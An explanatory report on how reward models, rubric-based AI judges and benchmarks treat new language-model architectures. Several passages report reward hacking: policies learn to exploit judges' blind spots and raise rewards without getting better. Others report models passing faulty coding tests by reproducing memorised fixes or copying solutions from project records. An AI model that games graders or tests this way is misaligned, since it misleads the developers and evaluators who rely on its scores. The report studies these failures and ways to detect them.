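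The evidence for diffusion models comes mainly from images. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) describes how researchers first tuned image generators with hand-written rewards, such as how well an image compresses. DPOK, a 2023 method, replaced these rewards with feedback from models trained on large collections of human preferences. This kind of grader needs only the finished image, as a text reward model needs only the finished answer.

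However, a score for the finished image gives a diffusion model little guidance, because it doesn't show which of the many steps made the image better or worse. Some researchers therefore build reward models into the generator. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) adds a few tokens to a frozen image generator and trains them to predict the final score from a noisy, half-finished image. The paper reports that this method gets better results than ordinary reinforcement learning and uses up to 33 times less processor time. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also makes its reward model from an image generator rather than from a vision-language model.

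These designs give up portability for more useful feedback. A reward model that reads one generator's half-finished images can't be moved to a different kind of network. A similar tradeoff applies to diffusion language models. An existing reward model could score their completed answers, but it was trained on complete text and would have little basis for scoring an answer that is still half blank. The improvements in LLaDA and Dream described earlier came from checkers, so they don't show how well a transformer's reward model would train a diffusion language model.

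Reward models can work without the standard scoring head. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses diffusion to generate a range of possible scores for each answer, because people often disagree about which answer is better. Training with these scores improved the policy. This supports the advice to reuse the recipe, since the same kind of preference data can train quite different graders.

### Making a new reward model, and what it costs

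The standard fix is to retrain the reward model on the new model's own answers. The new model writes several answers to each prompt, and people or an AI judge choose between them. The laboratory trains a reward model on these choices, preferably starting from a checkpoint of the new model. It then trains the new model only a limited distance from its starting point, collects fresh comparisons and repeats.

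Gao and colleagues used the formula to estimate that if the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, it gains an extra β · d · log k. In the earlier example, with β at 0.5 and d at 2.72, four rounds would raise the improvement from 1.36 to about 3.24. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so it suggests that fresh comparisons are valuable but is not a reliable guide to the size of the gain. At some point, dividing training into more rounds would stop helping.

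Each round needs new data. In the 2022 experiments, reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as much data helped substantially. There is no reliable formula for how much data is enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the OpenAI team varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for it.

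Real collections are much larger than that minimum. Tulu's has 270,000 pairs and Skywork's has 80,000. Malik and colleagues got worse reward models when they used only part of either. At two minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A large laboratory could hire enough people to finish in a few weeks, but a start-up might find it expensive to repeat this for every round.

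The computing requirements are harder to avoid. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this kind of training needs freshly generated answers for every update and requires the laboratory to run several large models at once. If the new architecture generates text slowly, both the comparisons and the training will take longer.

A laboratory could train a first reward model from its own architecture without collecting new labels, because existing preference pairs are plain text. The results with Skywork data suggest that such a model could be useful even if the prompts were not ideal. Reward models with the right starting checkpoint but less suitable prompts still raised Tulu's average by 2.9 to 4.4 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for those with matching prompts. The first reward model might be rather inaccurate if the new architecture were still weak, but the matched model that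 scored only 49.8 on RewardBench 2 still trained its policy well.

In the meantime, the laboratory could use an existing transformer's reward model to select answers, then fine-tune the new model on them. Wu and colleagues did this with a transformer, keeping the best of 64 answers to each prompt. In comparisons judged by a language model, answers from both this method and plain best-of-64 selection beat the original model's 60% to 80% of the time. Fine-tuning on selected answers needs no log-probabilities from the new architecture beyond those in its ordinary training loss. The selected answers would still carry the reward model's biases, and many rounds of selection and fine-tuning would bring back the risk of overoptimisation.

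Labelling has fallen in cost more than any other part of building a reward model. GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the better answer in all 270,000 of Tulu's pairs. A laboratory could label its new model's answers the same way for a small fraction of what human labelling costs, but its reward model would also learn the AI judge's mistakes.

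## AI judges and rubrics

A laboratory can also use an AI judge instead of a reward model. The judge needs no preference data because a rubric sets out the grading criteria.

### Grading one answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from medicine. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the recommended dose in the reference answer is about 150 mEq.

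Suppose the policy describes the patient correctly, notes that his condition is severe and needs care, works through the formula, and then recommends the full 780 mEq. A strict judge would apply the rubric as follows, using the weights from the team's experiments.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met |
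| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | Not met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then lowers the dose for safety | 0.7 | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Met |
| Says the base deficit indicates severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | Met |
| Mentions the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, 2.0 / 5.3, or about 0.38. An answer with a dangerous dose still gets more than a third of the maximum reward. A careless judge might also credit the fourth criterion because the answer includes the steps, even though it omits the lower dose. The reward would then rise to 0.51.

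An AI judge with a rubric is the most portable kind of grader. The judge reads only the prompt, the finished answer and the rubric, and it can grade answers with unusual layouts that a checker looking for a boxed answer could not parse. If a rubric penalises a new architecture unfairly, the laboratory can rewrite a sentence, whereas it would have to retrain a reward model with the same fault. NVIDIA already uses rubrics with its hybrid models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a teacher model for chat that NVIDIA trained on the average of separate scores for each criterion, instead of one overall score.

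Grading in medicine, law, business advice, long reports and creative writing depends heavily on AI judges and rubrics. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that open-ended medical and scientific questions have no automatic checks. Rubrics can help even where an automatic check exists, because a correct final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was good, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out.

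### How well rubric rewards work

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 answers to each prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment, they trained the model on about 3,500 of the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, which come with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by supervised fine-tuning | 20.4% |
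| A judge's mark out of 10, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark out of 10, after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric from a model that hadn't seen a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric from doctors | 34.8% |
| A rubric from a model that had seen a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark, which worked slightly better overall than adding up fixed weights. A good rubric added about 12 points compared with an unguided judge. The team has published rubrics for roughly 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, and a new architecture that reads and writes text could train on them immediately.

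The gains may be partly illusory, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the main evaluation. A policy that had only learned what GPT-4o-mini rates highly would have scored well too. On GPQA, where questions are multiple choice and scores hardly depend on the judge, rubrics beat the unguided judge by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

### How a judge's errors become rewards

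Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability a, and the judge accepts correct answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. The mean reward is

a · s + (1 − a) · f

If the policy is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the mean reward is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. If training then shifts all the policy's wrong answers to a kind that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the mean reward rises to 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66, although the policy is still right only 20% of the time. A laboratory that assumed the judge's error rates hadn't changed would calculate that the policy was right about 72% of the time.

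Training on hard tasks is especially vulnerable to a judge's errors. With a perfect checker, a group of four wrong answers has no effect on training, but if a judge wrongly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but training can increasingly favor answers that the bias overrates, as it does with a reward model.

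In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured reward hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted how many all three of these models rejected.

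| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medicine / science) | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end, even though the medical policy's performance on HealthBench had peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. In 36% of the judges' mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. In the rest, it assumed something that the answer hadn't stated or accepted a point that was only loosely related.

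Using a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to train the medical policy didn't solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The team ran each setting only once, and its panel also consists of language models, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

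Some defences work with any architecture. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes randomly chosen criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on any particular one. This raised the scores that a stronger judge gave the policy by up to 3% on one outside benchmark and 7% on another.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful way to detect when an AI judge has stopped being reliable. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrank as the panel's scores rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and measuring it required no outside judge. But the method uses the policy's log-probabilities, which a diffusion model can only estimate, so a laboratory switching to one could keep its judge and still lose this check.

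Policies trained this way can also do suspiciously well on benchmarks that use AI judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 90.8% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A model that small probably doesn't write nearly as well as o3, and more likely learned a style that judges overrate. If a new architecture got the same score by learning such a style, its developers might well mistake the result for a breakthrough.

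### Would judges mark down unfamiliar writing?

A new architecture could also lose marks because it doesn't write like the models that grade it. The closest evidence is about judges preferring their own answers or those of related models.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could also check, so it was clear when a judge was wrong. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, though, and GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A committee of judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

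Hiding which model wrote an answer wouldn't reduce AI judges' bias much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that telling judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias. Removing the rubric left the bias in place for seven of the eight judges, so the wording of the criteria didn't cause it in those seven.

The leading explanation for self-preference is familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges gave higher marks than people did to text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four model families in 9,312 judgements, with no judge grading its own answers. Judges from the same family as the writer gave an answer 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. The text was also more predictable to them: guessing the next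 token was, on average, like choosing between two equally likely options, compared with four for judges from other families. Accounting for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though this is only a correlation. If familiarity is the cause, a new architecture with an unusual style would be at a disadvantage with every existing judge.

Several other results suggest a smaller risk:

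- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found only a weak correlation, of about −0.3 to −0.4, between how surprising the judge found a text and how much it preferred it.
- Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that judges often favour a wrong answer because they can't solve the question, whoever wrote the answer. After controlling for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although those made up most of the measured effect.
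- Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two model families through their training after pretraining. The models' stories became more predictable, but their taste as judges barely moved towards predictable stories. Length and display order influenced them more than before.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, offers the most useful result for predicting how AI judges would treat a new architecture. He reanalysed 21,828 choices that five models made between a description written by a person and one written by a model. The models showed no detectable preference for their own writing, but all of them favoured model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time. This preference would probably help a new architecture that learned from transformers' demonstrations,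 but it might hurt one that learned only from human writing or developed its own style through trial and error.

A different way of generating text may not produce an unfamiliar style. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of text from LLaDA and a Llama model. Perplexity expresses the difficulty of predicting each token as a number of equally likely options, so a higher value means less predictable text.

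| Task | Human original | Llama | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing a paper's abstract | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| Writing an abstract from its title | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |

LLaDA's text was much less predictable than Llama's in the first task and more predictable in the second. The first result may not reflect LLaDA's own style, because its rephrasings kept more of the human author's wording. GPT-2 is also far weaker than any current judge.

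There appears to be no published test of whether AI judges mark down text from non-transformers. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025), a study of masked diffusion models, used GPT-4.1 to choose between answers, and NVIDIA has used transformers to grade its hybrid models at large scale. Judges can therefore grade such text, but neither case shows whether they grade it fairly. A fairly cheap experiment could test this by collecting pairs of answers that human experts rate equally, one from a transformer and one from a hybrid or diffusion model, and seeing which the judges prefer.

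A uniform penalty would matter less in training than in evaluation. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so if a judge took 0.1 off the score of every answer from the new model, the advantages would stay the same. But answers within the group that read more like a transformer's would get higher rewards, and training would gradually remove whatever was distinctive about the new model's writing. When a judge compares two different models, the full penalty affects the result. The laboratory could have another model rewrite both answers in the same style before the judging. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which this cut self-preference by a third to a half.

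### Can a judge grade work better than its own?

If a new architecture is worth building, it should eventually do better work than the transformers that grade it. Optimists argue that transformers could still grade that work, because checking an answer is easier than producing one. People who can't solve a Sudoku, for example, can still check a completed one. A rubric makes the judge's job easier because an expert has already decided what a good answer contains. A judge grading the bicarbonate answer only has to find "about 150 mEq" in the text and doesn't need to know the right dose. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size recognise the better of two medical answers, and helped the smallest judges most.

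Whether this argument holds depends on the criterion. Pombal and colleagues measured how often judges were right about whether a response followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, and whether a program would pass a given test. The judges could read the program but not run it.

| Judge | Simple instructions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 77% |
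| Qwen3 235B | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 97% |

A tiny model is about as good as GPT-5 at checking simple instructions. It does worse than chance on programs, because judging them requires working out what the code does, which takes much of the skill needed to write it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly found that judges wrongly favoured their own incorrect answers particularly on questions they were bad at answering. Having them reason at length before the verdict reduced this, although Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on simple instructions.

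The formula for the mean reward describes the ceiling more exactly. When the policy improves, its reward rises in proportion to s − f, the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. In the earlier example, this difference was 0.85 at first and 0.30 once the policy had found the judge's weakness. A judge that can't do the task itself can still be useful as long as the difference is above zero. But when the difference is small, the policy can raise its reward more easily by finding errors the judge misses than by getting better at the task, and when it is zero, getting better doesn't raise the reward at all.

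This ceiling keeps rising, because developers can train judges too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes how NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B as a judge that reasons about two answers before scoring them. The judge's results on two public tests improved steadily. If the new architecture became more capable than existing transformers, it could be used as the judge, though it might score its own writing too highly. A laboratory could also combine several judges. *Judging the Judges* includes the amount of disagreement in a panel in the training reward. Agreement between judges would still not prove that an answer is right, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

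AI judges will probably remain adequate for longest where experts can state in advance what a good answer contains. They are least useful for original research, because nobody can write a reference answer for a discovery that hasn't been made. There, a laboratory would have to rely on experiments, formal proofs or slow review by specialists.

### Permission to use a judge

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published terms that restrict customers from using their services to develop competing models. The wording varies by product and changes over time, so a laboratory would have to check its own contract. Because a commercial judge's verdicts are outputs of the service, training a rival model on them could break such terms, even if the model is never trained on text the judge wrote. A company that owns its judge doesn't have this problem. For example, OpenAI can grade a new architecture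 with its own GPT models, but a start-up might need OpenAI's agreement to use them this way.

The best-known dispute over this involves DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributes more than 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. Some of these, it says, had Claude grade answers against rubrics as a reward model for reinforcement learning, while others collected written-out reasoning or produced "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions.

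Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges involved grading. Even if all 150,000 did, at one verdict per attempt they would cover only about a tenth of the attempts in Nemotron 3 Ultra's main reinforcement learning run. That might be enough for a small training run or for training a separate reward model. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the exchanges to specific DeepSeek researchers, but its post doesn't include the underlying records.

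None of the three laboratories had responded publicly or answered requests for comment when TechInformed reported the allegations. In the article, Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation is "often blurry". Anthropic's legal options seem limited because it probably has no copyright in Claude's outputs and would have to rely on its contract terms.

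A laboratory can avoid most of these difficulties by running an open-weight judge on its own machines, subject to the model's licence. The judge then stays the same throughout a training run, and no provider can withdraw it. An open judge can be nearly as accurate as a commercial one. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of medical criteria, compared with 92.6% for GPT-5. But open models vary widely, and Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9% and wrongly credited 37.1% of all the criteria. A good open judge isn't necessarily cheap either, as GPT-OSS-120B cost the team substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, the commercial judge that their policies had easily fooled.

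## Benchmarks as a measure of a new architecture

Once a laboratory has trained a new model with checkers and judges, it needs to compare the model with existing transformers. Many benchmarks work like training environments. The model writes an answer or takes actions, and a grader scores the result. For other benchmarks, the evaluation suite compares the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed list of answers. A diffusion language model can't compute those probabilities exactly.

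### Two ways to score a question

*From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that a single benchmark can often be run in either a generated or a multiple-choice version. In the generated version, the model writes its answer as free text and a program compares it with the correct one. In the multiple-choice version, the suite calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. The multiple-choice version takes less compute because a transformer needs only one pass through the network per listed answer, instead of one for every token it writes. It also works on a pretrained model that can't yet follow instructions, the stage at which a laboratory most wants to know whether a new design is promising.

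*Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) evaluates five large diffusion models with lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source suite that scores in both ways.

| Benchmark | Task | What the suite scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer general knowledge questions | Probabilities of the listed answers |
| HellaSwag | Choose a sensible ending for a short passage | Probabilities, adjusted for length |
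| MMLU-Redux | Answer corrected MMLU questions | The first token the model writes |
| GSM8K | Solve word problems | The last number in the written answer |
| HumanEval, MBPP | Write short programs | Whether the program passes its tests |
| Sudoku | Complete a grid | Whether the grid obeys the rules |

The adjustment for length is necessary because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) follows a common convention by using the plain log-probability for MMLU and dividing it by the number of characters for tests whose answers vary in length.

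### One question under four scoring rules

A question in HellaSwag's style might begin "To put out a small fire in a frying pan, you should ..." and offer the choices "smother it" and "pour water". The choices are equally long, and each word is one token. A left-to-right model might give "smother" a probability of 0.30 and then "it" 0.60, which multiply to 0.18. It might give "pour" 0.20 and then "water" 0.50, which multiply to 0.10. The suite records "smother it", the correct answer, because it has the higher probability.

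A diffusion model could have the same probabilities in that order, but it can also fill in the second word first. Suppose it gives "it" a probability of 0.10 and then "smother" 0.50, so "smother it" gets 0.05. Suppose it also gives "water" 0.25 and then "pour" 0.40, so "pour water" again gets 0.10. The recorded answer then depends on how the evaluator combines the probabilities from the two orders.

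| Scoring rule | "smother it" | "pour water" | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both orders (exact if the model picks its order at random) | 0.115 | 0.100 | Right |
| ELBO, the usual training bound | 0.095 | 0.100 | Wrong |
| Predict both words at once from blanks | 0.030 | 0.050 | Wrong |
| Start with the word the model is surest of | 0.180 | 0.100 | Right |

The model is identical in all four rows. The first rule is infeasible for long answers, so evaluators have to use one of the others. The ELBO estimate is also noisy. With a single random order, "smother it" would score 0.18 half the time and 0.05 the other half.

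A model that gives no probabilities can't take this kind of test. The evaluator would have to label the choices A and B and have the model write a letter instead. That works for any model that reads and writes, although a model early in its training might know the answer and still not reply with a letter. Mamba hybrids give probabilities, so they can take the test without this change.

### What evaluators of diffusion models do instead

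Bertolani and colleagues estimated the probabilities by random sampling for Dream, LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5. For SDLM and Fast-dLLM, they blanked out the whole answer and predicted every token in one pass, as in the third row of the example. They followed each model's original paper, so the scores they compare were calculated using different rules.

Fast-dLLM's results show how hard such scores are to interpret. It scored 83.4% on GSM8K and 69.5% on HumanEval, where it wrote its answers, but only 30.8% on HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%. The team concluded that the model was weak at language tasks. The scoring rule could also have lowered the HellaSwag score, because it has the model predict each word of a long ending without the others. The rule would have less effect on MMLU, where the answer is normally a single letter, and Fast-dLLM scored 68.0% there. However, SDLM scored 69.7% on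 HellaSwag under the same rule, and Fast-dLLM also had the lowest translation score of all the models, so the rule is probably not the whole explanation. Having Fast-dLLM write the letter of its chosen ending would help show how much the rule affected its score.

Changing only the estimator can have a large effect on a model's benchmark score. *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (2026) introduces an estimator that needs about as much computation as a single random sample. With the same LLaDA model, it beat the single-sample method by 23.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by 8.9% on GPQA. It was also more accurate than averaging 32 samples.

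In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) scored iLLaDA, a diffusion model they trained from scratch, with a rule like the one in the last row of the example. They state that the result is "not a likelihood estimate" but a way to compare a fixed set of answers. Switching from likelihood scoring to this rule raised iLLaDA's HellaSwag score from 74.3 to 76.6 and its ARC-Challenge score from 60.2 to 60.8. Before instruction training, iLLaDA averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks and the transformer Qwen2.5 7B averaged 63.3. Scoring HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge by likelihood would have cut iLLaDA's lead by more than half.

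The rule may well be fairer to iLLaDA, because it resembles the way the model generates text. But if a team picks a rule because it gives the new model higher scores, the new model gains an advantage unless the team picks the transformer's rule the same way. Another option is to build a left-to-right mode into the model, as with the Sigma models in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*. These models can rank answers by exact probabilities from that mode, but the score then doesn't measure how well they perform in diffusion mode.

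Scoring generated answers avoids the probability problem, but a diffusion model's score then depends on its generation settings. Yang and colleagues tuned these settings separately for each model and benchmark in their baseline tests. Bertolani and colleagues also report each model's best result. They found that allowing longer answers helped with mathematics and programming at first, but that scores mostly levelled off or fell beyond 256 to 512 tokens. A left-to-right model has fewer settings to adjust, so this tuning gives a diffusion model more chances to get a high score by chance. Choosing the settings on separate practice questions would remove most of that advantage.

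Accuracy scores also don't measure how much computation a model uses, so a laboratory could match a transformer's score with a design that is far too expensive to sell. In Bertolani's measurements, Dream used about 1,200 times as much computation as Qwen3-8B to answer GSM8K questions, while Fast-dLLM used 1.7 times as much.

The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends reporting both likelihood measures and scores on generated answers, since a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. For an architecture that generates text in an unfamiliar way, the scores on generated answers are the better guide to usefulness, because a customer would receive those answers.

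### How much the harness matters

Scoring only a model's actions doesn't make a benchmark neutral, because the harness still controls what the model can remember. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual games, with ARC Prize's Standard harness. It scored 99.9% with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long conversation (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

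| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at its lowest setting than with the Standard harness at its highest. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

The explanation is what the model keeps from one turn to the next. Each game lasts many turns, and the player has to work out the rules along the way. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long (compaction).

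OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later measurements of Astra suggest the same effect.

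OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so we can't use these results to predict how much another architecture would lose. The loss would depend on where the architecture stores what it has learned. A Mamba hybrid couldn't reread parts of the conversation that the harness had deleted, and a model that learns by changing its weights would lose everything it had learned if each request went to a fresh copy. A model that takes good notes might lose very little.

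A laboratory could write an adapter for its own architecture, just as OpenAI's features made an adapter possible for Astra. Evaluators would then have to trust that the stored state contained only what the model had learned during the test. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that its adapter preserves for Astra, and a recurrent network's internal state would be even harder to inspect.

ARC Prize therefore treats the two scores as separate measurements. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the adapter measures what a model can do with the features designed for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between them, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score is 62.7%,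 which is still a very large improvement.

### Models that keep learning

Most benchmarks start each task afresh so that one result doesn't affect another. If a model is designed to keep learning, these resets hide that ability, but removing them can leak answers from earlier tasks into later ones. SWE-bench Verified, for example, draws its 500 issues from only 12 Python projects, so a model could legitimately get better at a project as it fixed more of its issues. But the tasks use copies of the code from different dates, and a later copy may contain the fix for an earlier issue. A model that saw the later copy first could remember the fix instead of working it out.

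Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure learning by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before every task. The normalised gain is

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here r_with and r_without are the average rewards with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible average. A system that scores 0.6 with experience and 0.5 without it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. A stronger system that scores 0.8 both ways has a gain of zero, because it has learned nothing from the earlier tasks.

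In one of the team's tests, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, such as `vrf` for whether a purchase was verified. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering what the labels mean. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The team explains that nobody could build such a test by stringing together existing benchmark tasks, because those tasks are independent by design. A strong model can do well on them without learning anything along the way.

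Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history left in the prompt. Purpose-built memory systems did no better. One, ACE, cost twice as much to run and gained 8.6%. The team also separates adapting to new information from keeping useful knowledge when conditions change. The second matters particularly for a model that updates its weights, because new learning can overwrite old skills.

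*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. A system has to pass one level to reach the next, and experience from earlier levels helps with later ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These rates reflect both general ability and learning, and a learner that starts badly never reaches the levels where its experience would help. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) is closer to the gain measure because it compares doing tasks in sequence with doing each one independently. It has five series of 100 tasks.

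*Continual Learning Exam* and Asawa's team tested only systems with fixed weights, which learn by storing text, but both benchmarks could also test a model that changes its weights. An evaluator could measure how much such a model gains from experience by comparing a normal run with a second run in which the original weights are restored before each task. However, Asawa's team chose tasks that only frontier models can do reasonably well, so a promising but weak model might score close to zero with or without experience.

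### Saturated and faulty tests

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared it saturated. The current version has 43 problems, so a model with a new architecture could beat Astra by only one problem, however much better it was.

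Faulty questions can make scores meaningless well below 100%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a check of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue description, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

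Some models can pass such tests because the original fix was in their training data. All the frontier models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the fix or exact details of the issue for at least some problems. Comparisons between architectures therefore depend on what each model was trained on. Training on these projects would make a new model look better than it really was, while a model trained without them would look worse than its rivals. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, close to the 84% that a model could reach by solving only the problems without known faults.

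OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Yet the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of the faulty tests accept incomplete fixes, which partly explains how models passed broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

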